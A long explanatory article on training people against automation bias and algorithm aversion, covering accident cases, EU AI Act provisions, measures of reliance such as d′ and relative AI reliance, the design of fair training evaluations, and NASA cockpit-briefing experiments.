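# Training people against automation bias and algorithm aversion: the interventions tested and how they are evaluated

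## Two opposite errors in using automated advice, and what training is meant to change

Automated advice is any reading, warning or recommendation that a machine produces and a person decides whether to act on, such as a position on a ship's satellite receiver, a mark on a mammogram or a chatbot's answer to a legal question. People who work with such advice make two opposite mistakes, following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Employers, schools and armed forces try to reduce both mistakes by training. Their methods range from a one-paragraph warning to sessions in which an instructor makes the machine fail. The recurring question is whether these methods help people tell good advice from bad or only make them trust all advice less.

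The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a case of following wrong advice. In June 1995, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than a day, the officers plotted the positions it displayed, and the autopilot steered by them. Nobody compared them with the positions from the radio-navigation receiver on the bridge. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it struck a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts.

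A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows the reverse error. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend because another aircraft was crossing their path. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system correctly signalled a climb. The crew kept descending and hit a cargo plane whose crew was following their own system's signal to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

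### The terms and where they come from

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, so that its errors become the user's. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in aviation human factors, the study of how pilots and their equipment work together. Later definitions are often looser. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information".

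Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did whenever they steered by a false position. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The ship's autopilot raised no alarm about the lost satellite signal, and the officers did not notice the loss for the rest of the voyage.

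Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The term also entered the research literature from aviation, through incident reports. A pilot who never checks the backup instrument is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

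Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, often after seeing it err. The term comes from research on forecasting and judgment, which since the 1950s had compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and mostly found the formulas as good or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it.

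These origins still influence the training. Aviation researchers ask why people miss a machine's failures, so they tend to teach vigilance, while forecasting researchers ask why people don't use a machine that is better on average, so they tend to teach acceptance. Neither approach is safe to apply to a system whose quality varies from case to case.

### Biases and error counts

Experimenters cannot observe a bias directly, so they count over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These counts can differ from the underlying biases. Someone who never checks a system but happens to receive fifty correct recommendations in a row has automation bias and still gets a perfect score. Someone who checks carefully and is still fooled is counted as over-relying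 without having the bias. Algorithm aversion also requires that the algorithm be better than the alternative, so a surgeon who sensibly ignores a poor system makes an error on the one day it is right, but does not show algorithm aversion.

Automation bias is harder to establish outside the laboratory. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a single decision will rarely prove it in court, because establishing a bias usually takes many data points and requires knowing what the unbiased answer would have been. In their hiring example, a company sells software that picks candidates for interview, and it defines unfairness as inviting any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-invited group. If ten men and ten women apply and the software picks four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the seller's rule.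 The employer may still judge it fair, and a court applying European discrimination law need not follow the seller's percentage either. Until they agree on what counts as fair, nobody can determine whether a recruiter who accepted the list over-relied on it.

The strict definition of automation bias does not fit cases where people have no way to check the advice, because the advice does not replace any checking. Suppose the *Royal Majesty* had carried no second receiver and had sailed in fog, out of reach of any buoy. The officers would have followed the same wrong positions, and an experimenter would have scored the same over-reliance, but training them to be more vigilant would not have kept the ship off the shoal. At most, training could have taught them how often such receivers fail and when to slow down. A clerk who sees only a risk score is in the same position. People can also lose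 their ability to check advice as they use automation. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it.

In the other hard case, Überlingen, the advice was right but the user had good reason to doubt it. The Tupolev's crew had a contrary order from a controller whose job was to keep aircraft apart, and the German investigators found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew's continued descent counts as under-reliance, but calling it algorithm aversion would be a stretch, because nothing suggests that they distrusted the collision-avoidance system itself. International regulators later made clear that pilots are to follow the system even against the controller. Drilling crews in that rule is a kind of training, but it addresses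 a gap in procedure rather than a bias.

### Proposed causes, and the training that would fit each

Researchers have proposed several causes, and each suggests a different lesson.

Saving effort is the best supported of these explanations. Checking takes time, and a ready answer removes the pressure to spend it. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If effort is the cause, telling people that machines err will do little, since many already know it. They would need practice checking quickly, or to know which few cases deserve a slow check. An employer could also make corrections easier, which would require no training.

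Overrating the machine, by contrast, rests on a belief that instruction might change. In the same experiment, participants with more favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer errors. They already held those attitudes, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show whether changing an attitude would change the behaviour. The training that best fits this error is failure exposure, in which the learner works with a system that is made to fail, and teaching about a particular system's strengths and weaknesses. General AI literacy teaching, which covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output, addresses the same belief less directly.

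Some people check automated advice less carefully because they feel that the machine, or a colleague, shares the responsibility. Laux and Ruschemeier list the user's accountability for outcomes among the factors behind automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it. An instructor can tell learners that they are responsible for the decision, but whether they believe it will depend on what their employer does after a mistake.

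People with accurate beliefs about a machine may still miss its errors when their attention is elsewhere. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not overcome it. Employers control the workload itself, but training for this problem would have to let people practice dividing their attention under a realistic workload, which a lecture cannot do.

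The leading hypothesis about under-reliance is that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a human's. They may stop using a forecasting model after seeing it make one error, yet keep a human forecaster with a worse record. Training based on this hypothesis is almost the reverse of failure exposure. It shows learners the algorithm's record beside their own, over enough cases that single errors have less influence on their judgment, and teaches them to expect some errors from any good forecaster.

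The same lesson can therefore help one learner and harm another. A session that shows many machine failures may correct someone who thought the system was infallible, but reinforce the prejudice of someone who already wanted to switch it off.

### Debiasing training and in-task aids

Debiasing training is instruction or practice, given before the work, that aims to reduce a systematic error of judgment. An in-task aid is a prompt, warning, confidence signal or required step that appears while the person is deciding. The two differ in timing, though their content may be identical. For example, the statement "This system misses small fractures" is training when an instructor teaches it before the work begins, and an in-task aid when it appears beside an X-ray that someone is reading.

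Laux and Ruschemeier draw on efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts. Their list of measures includes both in-task aids, such as reminders built into the screen, and training, such as courses on how biases arise. It also includes slower decisions, simpler tasks and testing people before they get the job, which are changes to the work or to hiring. "Reliance drills", which Bengio and colleagues mention as a way for organisations to test whether staff rely too much on AI, are a borderline case. They happen on the job and mainly measure behaviour, but they also teach employees who fail one and are told about it.

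Training and in-task aids can fail in different ways. Training works only if learners remember it at the right moment on the job, with nothing on the screen to help. An in-task aid appears at the right moment by design, but users may learn to click past it, and it stops helping once the software changes. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that lend some support to both approaches. One is that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which favours good early training. Another is that making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract mental shortcuts. An aid can enforce that kind of thinking during the task.

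Claims that a short training course works go against the field's best-known review, in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But the review predates nearly all the experiments on modern AI advice, and a course could be worthwhile without preventing the bias entirely, for example if it halved commission errors.

### How a cure for one error causes the other

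Both errors depend partly on how readily a person accepts advice in general. Training that changes only this general readiness reduces one error but increases the other.

If a system is right in 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, a user who always accepts its answer gets 90 right and makes ten errors of over-reliance. If a warning then makes this user reject one answer in five, with no idea which ones are wrong, the user rejects two of the ten wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. Errors of over-reliance fall from ten to eight, which would look like a success in a study that measured nothing else, but correct decisions fall from 90 to 74. In general, if the system is right with probability *p* and the user blindly rejects a share *r* of its answers, the user is right with probability *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1). Every increase in blind rejection therefore lowers accuracy when the system is right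 more than half the time.

Persuading the same user to trust the system again would return accuracy to 90 and over-reliance to ten. To do better than the machine alone, the user has to learn which answers to reject. Someone who rejects eight of the ten wrong answers and only five of the 90 right ones scores 93. Researchers call this ability discrimination (d′), and they call the general readiness to accept advice the criterion (c). Much of the dispute over training is about which of the two a given course has changed.

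Blind suspicion can still be reasonable when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If missing a tumour is far worse than taking a needless second look, 18 needless looks may be acceptable for the sake of two catches. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that European law could rest on a similar choice, tolerating some human error as long as people keep the power to decide. They also point out that false corrections harm both the organisation that uses the system and the people whose cases its staff then decide wrongly.

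### Why organisations train for this

Accidents are one reason to train people against automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. It recommends training alongside better design and procedures because automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors. Bengio and colleagues include AI literacy teaching among the proposed remedies but stress that its usefulness depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. Training does not remove the convenience that often leads people to hand work to AI.

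The law is another reason, at least in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. In the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The text calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias in the Act, which does not mention algorithm aversion. They see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by printing a notice, and they argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. Article 14 binds the provider, but the bias arises in the workplace of the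 customer, or "deployer", whom Article 26 requires to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed the high-risk obligations. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product-safety law. As of late 2026, then, no provider yet has a duty to make anyone aware of automation bias.

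Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, already applies and covers AI systems of every risk level, but the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because of the burden on smaller companies. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms on its *AI literacy* page that organisations need no standard course or certificate. It recommends that they record who attended what and regularly evaluate whether the measures met their objectives. Organisations set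 those objectives themselves, so a company can comply without ever testing whether its staff have become better at spotting a wrong answer.

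## How reliance on advice is measured, and what a fair test of training needs

To find out whether a course has made staff better at spotting wrong answers, an employer has to measure how they use advice. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this, and the same course can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, most of them published since 2023. It found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance and listed ten formulas for measuring reliance.

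### Accepting right advice and wrong advice

The simplest measures are the share of right advice that a person accepts, *H*, and the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, *F*. The rate of over-reliance is *F*, and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − *H*.

An invented example shows why an evaluator needs to measure how often people accept both right and wrong answers. Suppose a system's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. Before training, a user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. After course A, the user accepts 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If the user takes course B instead, they accept 74 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

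Both courses cut over-reliance from 70% to 40%, so an evaluator who counted only the accepted errors would rate them equally. But before training, people made 82 correct decisions, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting six wrong ones. That total rises to 86 after course B but falls to 72 after course A, which is below the 80 they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Experimenters often pay more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and eight did so for under-reliance, although some of the others captured under-reliance in a different way.

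The most common measure in the review, used in 16 experiments, was the share of final answers that were right. Employers care about this number, but it mixes the decision to accept or reject advice with the user's own skill at the task. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one. If the graduate of course B finds the right answer in half of the 12 cases where they reject wrong advice, and accepts 74 right answers as before, they end up with 80 right answers, the same as if they had accepted all the advice. Teaching people to spot errors raises the number of right answers only if they, or a colleague, can do better than the machine on the cases where they reject its advice.

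Other measures don't account for whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. Both rise whether people follow good advice or bad advice, so they can show that a course changed behaviour but not whether the change was an improvement.

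### Separating discrimination from suspicion

People can make a higher share of correct decisions without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Accepting slightly more advice, whether right or wrong, would produce the same gain whenever right advice outnumbers wrong.

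Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two possibilities. Discrimination and the criterion are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.95) is about 1.64 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. If a person accepts wrong and right advice equally readily, *H* equals *F* and *d′* is zero. A negative *c* means a general tendency to accept advice, and a positive *c* means a tendency to reject it.

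| Invented example | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 72 | 86 |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.12 | 0.93 | 1.69 |
| Criterion, *c* | −1.08 | −0.21 | −0.59 |

Course A has mainly made the user more suspicious. The user now accepts much less advice and is, if anything, slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept. Course B has raised discrimination by about half and has also made the user somewhat more cautious. Real courses will often change both discrimination and caution, so an evaluation should report the two numbers together.

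The best criterion depends on how accurate the person and the system are. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In their model, a neutral criterion is best when the person and the system are about equally accurate, and a readiness to accept advice is better when the system is more accurate. In one dataset, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI system 87% of the time. These people would have gained from accepting more advice even if their discrimination had not improved, so training them in scepticism would have been a mistake. In another dataset, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88% and the system 84%. A general push towards or away from accepting advice would have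 done little there. Advised people would have needed a large rise in discrimination to match an alternative procedure in which a second person settles each disagreement between human and machine.

What *d′* and *c* mean in a given study depends on what the experimenters counted. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, count correcting an error in the AI's output as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm. This reversal leaves *d′* unchanged but flips the sign of *c*, so a high *c* in their paper means too little intervention. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 participants, uses the same symbols for how well people judged whether a theme was present in a text, with or without AI help, so its values measure performance on the task rather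 than how people treat advice.

Discrimination is also hard to estimate from a small number of answers. If a test contains five wrong answers and a participant rejects all of them, *F* is zero and *z*(*F*) is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction of adding one half to the count and one to the total, so that zero out of five becomes 0.5/6, or about 0.08. The corrected figure is still a rough estimate from five observations, and they advise estimating discrimination across several tasks.

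### Answers given before the advice

People often accept advice because it matches what they already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that such cases reveal nothing about reliance, since nobody can tell whether the person followed the machine or themselves. They therefore ask participants to answer first, then show the advice, then let them revise, and they look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ. They propose two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out in full. In words:

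Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person replaced a wrong first answer with right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Suppose that the tasks in the invented example are yes-or-no questions, and that the user never abandons a first answer that the advice confirms. Working alone, the user gets 70 of the 100 right: 56 of the 80 where the advice is right and 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. Before training, the user accepts right advice in 20 of the 24 cases where the first answer was wrong, a RAIR of 0.83, and resists wrong advice in six of the 14 cases where the first answer was right, an RSR of 0.43. Both courses raise RSR to 0.86, but RAIR falls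 to 0.75 after course B and to 0.17 after course A. After course A, the user seldom corrects a wrong answer by taking the system's advice. The plain acceptance rate for right advice, 75%, doesn't show this because the user already agreed with most of the advice accepted.

Discrimination also changes when only disagreements are counted. After course A, *d′* is 0.93 over all 100 cases. Over the 38 disagreements, the user accepts four of 24 right answers and two of 14 wrong ones, so *d′* is about 0.10, close to guessing. After course B it is about 1.74. Berger and colleagues build their model on disagreements, so their values can't be compared with values from all cases.

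Real data can look much like course A. In the ten datasets, people and the AI system disagreed in about a third of cases. When the system was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but when it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. An evaluator who tested these people only on wrong advice would conclude that they needed no training.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, so reporting only one is not enough. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people adopted right advice more often when its explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the decision. But people shown examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people shown no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more likely to accept advice in general, which improved one ratio and worsened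 the other.

Different definitions can also give the same user very different rates of over-reliance. Before training, the user in the example accepts 14 of 20 wrong answers, a rate of 70%. The user abandons a right first answer for wrong advice in eight cases. That is 57% of the 14 cases where it could happen, 21% of the 38 disagreements, and 8% of all 100 cases. Raees and Papangelis list the formula that gives 21% under "over-reliance". *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides by all cases. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, but most of the difference between that and a rate of 40% or 70% from another experiment could come from different denominators. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the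 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency between two sittings.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may make them rely on it less. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, and someone who has had to think the case through is better prepared to judge the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of this two-step method, but at work the advice often appears together with the case. The experiments may therefore show less over-reliance than the same people would show in their jobs. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring unaided skill on a separate set of cases, but then can't know what each person would have answered without advice in each advised case.

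### Advice on a scale

Much advice is a number, such as a price forecast or a percentage of tumour cells, and people can move part of the way toward it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average, and a study of cancer risk assessment in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way toward an AI system's estimate. A weight of about 0.5 is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as good as the person being advised, but a much better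 adviser deserves more weight.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can produce enormous weights when the two are very close. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who moves past it gets a weight above one. Researchers often clip these weights to zero or one, so the results no longer show that such moves happened. Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between zero and one, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. If the pathologist reacts to the prediction of 40% by going down from 20% to 10%, the ordinary weight is −0.5, but the variant gives 0.25, as though the pathologist had followed the advice a little.

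Neither version of the measure shows whether the person was right to move toward the advice. Experiments on algorithm aversion often report the average weight people gave to advice, but a higher average is a good result only if the advice was better than the person's own estimate. To judge a course meant to teach people to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, an evaluator would calculate the weight separately for each kind and check whether the gap is wider after training.

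### Whether people check, and how much they should

The measures described so far are based on participants' decisions, so they cannot distinguish a careful user from a lucky one. Experimenters can also record whether a participant opens the source document, looks at the raw reading, repeats the calculation or spends any time on the evidence before accepting the advice. These records of checking are useful in a test with few errors because they can be collected in every case, while over-reliance can be observed only when the advice is wrong.

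More checking is not always better, because an operator with many instruments cannot watch them all at once and sensibly looks least often at those that hardly ever fail. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will therefore be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators supervise machines, raised this objection around 2000 to the way researchers diagnosed complacency. Researchers who infer complacency from a missed failure assume that the operator should have been looking at that moment, and they have usually not shown this.

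If a check always catches an error, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *k*. Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *k* is the time or money a check takes, in the same units as *L*. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a check takes one minute, and an uncaught error causes two hours of rework. A check then saves an average of 0.12 minutes of rework but takes one minute, so a clerk who never checks is behaving reasonably. If an uncaught error instead causes 50 hours of rework, a check saves an average of three minutes, and a clerk who never checks is complacent.

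Researchers who accept Moray's point compare how much people actually check with a stated norm. In process-control experiments, for example, they list the readings an operator needs to confirm a diagnosis and count the share that the operator opens. In an office, the norm might be that a lawyer opens every cited judgment before filing a brief but only samples the system's spelling corrections. The evaluator has to set the norm before seeing the results and justify it by how often the system fails, how much harm a failure would do and how much time is available. A norm of checking everything is easy to score, but it answers Moray's objection only if the stakes justify that much checking. Without a norm, an evaluator can't tell whether a rise in checking from 10% to 60% of cases after a course corrected complacency or wasted the staff's time.

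Records of checking are limited because a person can open the right document without noticing that it contradicts the advice, and software logs don't record phone calls to colleagues. They are most useful alongside acceptance rates, where they help explain why a course worked or failed. If people who have taken the course check more but accept just as many wrong answers, they need to learn what to look for.

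### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires measure how far people say they trust a system or intend to rely on it. They are easy to administer, and most experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis included some self-report. But trust is an attitude and does not determine reliance, which is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation.

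In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores explained about 18% of the variation in following the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that people agreed with the system at the right times, because it would have concerned agreement in general.

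Questionnaires have an extra weakness when they follow a course. People who have just been taught that AI makes mistakes know what answer the organiser hopes for, so their replies may show only that they were listening. Classroom studies of AI teaching also find a gap between what learners report and what they do. Peh and colleagues, who have an interest in the point because they are developing a commercial performance test, cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

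### What a fair test of training needs

Even with a good measure, a fair test of training needs random assignment, meaning that chance decides who takes the course. Employees who volunteer for training on AI errors are probably more careful to begin with, and managers may send the people they worry about. Comparing the same people before and after a course is no substitute for random assignment, because they also get practice at the task and may grow suspicious of the system just from seeing its errors in the first test.

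The comparison group can be untrained, but a placebo-trained group is better. Its members spend the same time on a course that should not affect their judgment of advice, such as a tour of the software's menus. Compared with an untrained group, the trained group has had extra attention, more time with the system, and a strong hint that the experimenter expects the advice to contain errors, besides the lesson itself.

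A fair test also needs errors that a trained person could catch. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones, which do not. If all of a system's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to accept all of its advice when it is better than the person and none when it is worse. No course could then teach people to tell good advice from bad, so a test made of such errors would make every course look ineffective. Very obvious errors would make courses look more effective than they are. For generated text, Peh and colleagues insert kinds of errors that other researchers have found common in machine-written summaries. They place surprising but true statements beside these errors, so that a candidate who distrusts everything unusual loses marks. They insert the errors with a program because the AI model refused instructions to state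 falsehoods about the material, and its refusals sometimes included an explanation that gave away the trick.

The proportion of wrong advice is the easiest part of a test's design to misjudge. Experimenters like to make half the advice wrong, because this yields the most data on errors per hour. Suppose another invented course is tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Untrained people accept 46 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, so they make 61 correct decisions. Trained people accept 38 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so they make 73. Even *d′* rises, from 0.88 to 1.23, so the course looks like a clear success.

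Now suppose the trained staff keep the same acceptance rates in a job where 5% of the advice is wrong. In 1,000 cases, 950 answers are right and 50 are wrong. Untrained staff accept 874 of the right answers and reject 15 of the wrong ones, for 889 correct decisions. Trained staff accept 722 and reject 35, for 757. They catch 20 more errors but make 152 more needless rejections, so the training is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

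The reason is that the proper level of suspicion depends on how common errors are. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which says how many times likelier the evidence must be under wrong advice than under right advice before a person should step in:

threshold = (share of right advice / share of wrong advice) × (what is at stake when advice is right / what is at stake when it is wrong)

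The stakes are the benefit of the correct response plus the cost of the incorrect one. If the stakes are the same whether the advice is right or wrong, the threshold is 1 when half the advice is wrong and 19 when 5% is wrong. People who have learned to step in at a threshold of 1 will therefore step in far too often at work if errors are rare there. They may adjust once they notice how rarely the system errs, but then they will also catch fewer errors than the test suggested.

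Testing takes longer when the proportion of wrong advice is realistic. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a test of 20 randomly drawn cases contains one error on average, and more than a third of such tests contain none. One solution is to give each participant a long run of right advice followed by one error, and record how they respond. This first failure deserves separate attention anyway, because with a reliable system at work, it may well be the one that does the damage. After people catch one mistake, they watch the system more closely, so an average over ten failures mostly describes people who are already on guard.

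A first failure yields only one yes-or-no observation per person, so the experiment needs many people. If 70% of untrained people follow the wrong advice, an experimenter needs about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 60% takes about 356 in each group. A small experiment that finds no effect may therefore have missed the benefit of a useful course. The experiments in the review had 309 participants on average, usually divided among several conditions, and in 20 of the 22 the participants were lay people or online crowd workers. Professionals are harder to recruit, and an experimenter with 28 pathologists will have to test each of them on many cases, which loses some of the realism of a rare failure.

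Most of the experiments also measured reliance in a single encounter with a system. Testing people immediately after a course favours the course, because they still remember the lesson and can guess that the test is about it. A test given weeks later, without a reminder, comes closer to measuring the lasting effect an employer wants. The test should also include a new task, since people may have memorised the particular errors they practised on. How new the task should be depends on what the course is meant to teach. People trained on one X-ray system need to handle new images from that system, but a general AI literacy course should prepare people to judge advice from a system they have never seen.

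## Warnings and briefings about machine error

The simplest training is to tell people, before they start work, that the machine makes mistakes. The message may be a general caution, an error rate, an instruction to check everything or a short lesson on automation bias. It takes a minute and costs almost nothing, so employers who train their staff will probably start with it.

### Briefing students in a simulated cockpit

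The dispute over whether briefings work began with experiments that Skitka and Mosier ran for NASA in the 1990s. Skitka's final report on that work, *Automation*, describes a simulator with several tasks on one screen. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told everyone who had the aid that it sometimes missed events or gave wrong recommendations, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

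In the first experiment, 80 students did these tasks, half of them with the aid and half without. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although they could have detected every error by checking the gauges or the map. On average, they estimated that 82% of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94%. So they had absorbed the warning that the aid could err, but still followed most of its wrong directives. The aid nevertheless raised correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7 per 100 events, so persuading students to ignore it would have been a poor solution.

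The next experiment tested stronger briefings on 144 students, who worked in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. All were told that the aid was imperfect. One group was told, as before, that they could check its directives against the gauges and the map, and another was told that they must check every directive. A third group got the same order to check, plus an explanation of automation bias and the omission and commission errors it causes. Each crew then faced six wrong directives and six unannounced events.

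| Briefing | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check the aid, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Crews that heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than crews given the usual instructions, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than crews that were only told they must check. The published means and standard deviations do not support that second result. Assuming 32 crews in each group, they give a test statistic (*F*) of about 3.8, not the reported 12.80. After this recalculation, crews that heard the explanation still did significantly better than crews given the usual instructions, but not significantly better than crews only told to check. The explanation of automation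 bias may therefore have added little to the order to check.

None of the briefings changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a wrong directive can remind the crew of the lesson, but nothing reminds them during an unannounced event. To catch those events, they would have had to keep scanning every gauge while also tracking the target. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

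Skitka did not report separately how each of the three groups handled correct directives, so the experiment cannot show directly whether the explanation helped crews tell correct directives from incorrect ones or only made them more reluctant to press buttons. The first is more likely, because the gauges were infallible and always in view, so a crew that looked at them had no reason to reject a correct directive.

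### Conflicting accounts, and a test with pilots

Summaries of this research conflict on which errors training reduced. The journal abstract of *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while a 1998 conference abstract reports fewer omission errors among students. The results in the NASA report support the journal version, because the analysis found no effect of training on omission errors and only the means for commission errors fell. The conference abstract may contain a mix-up of the two terms or reflect an earlier analysis.

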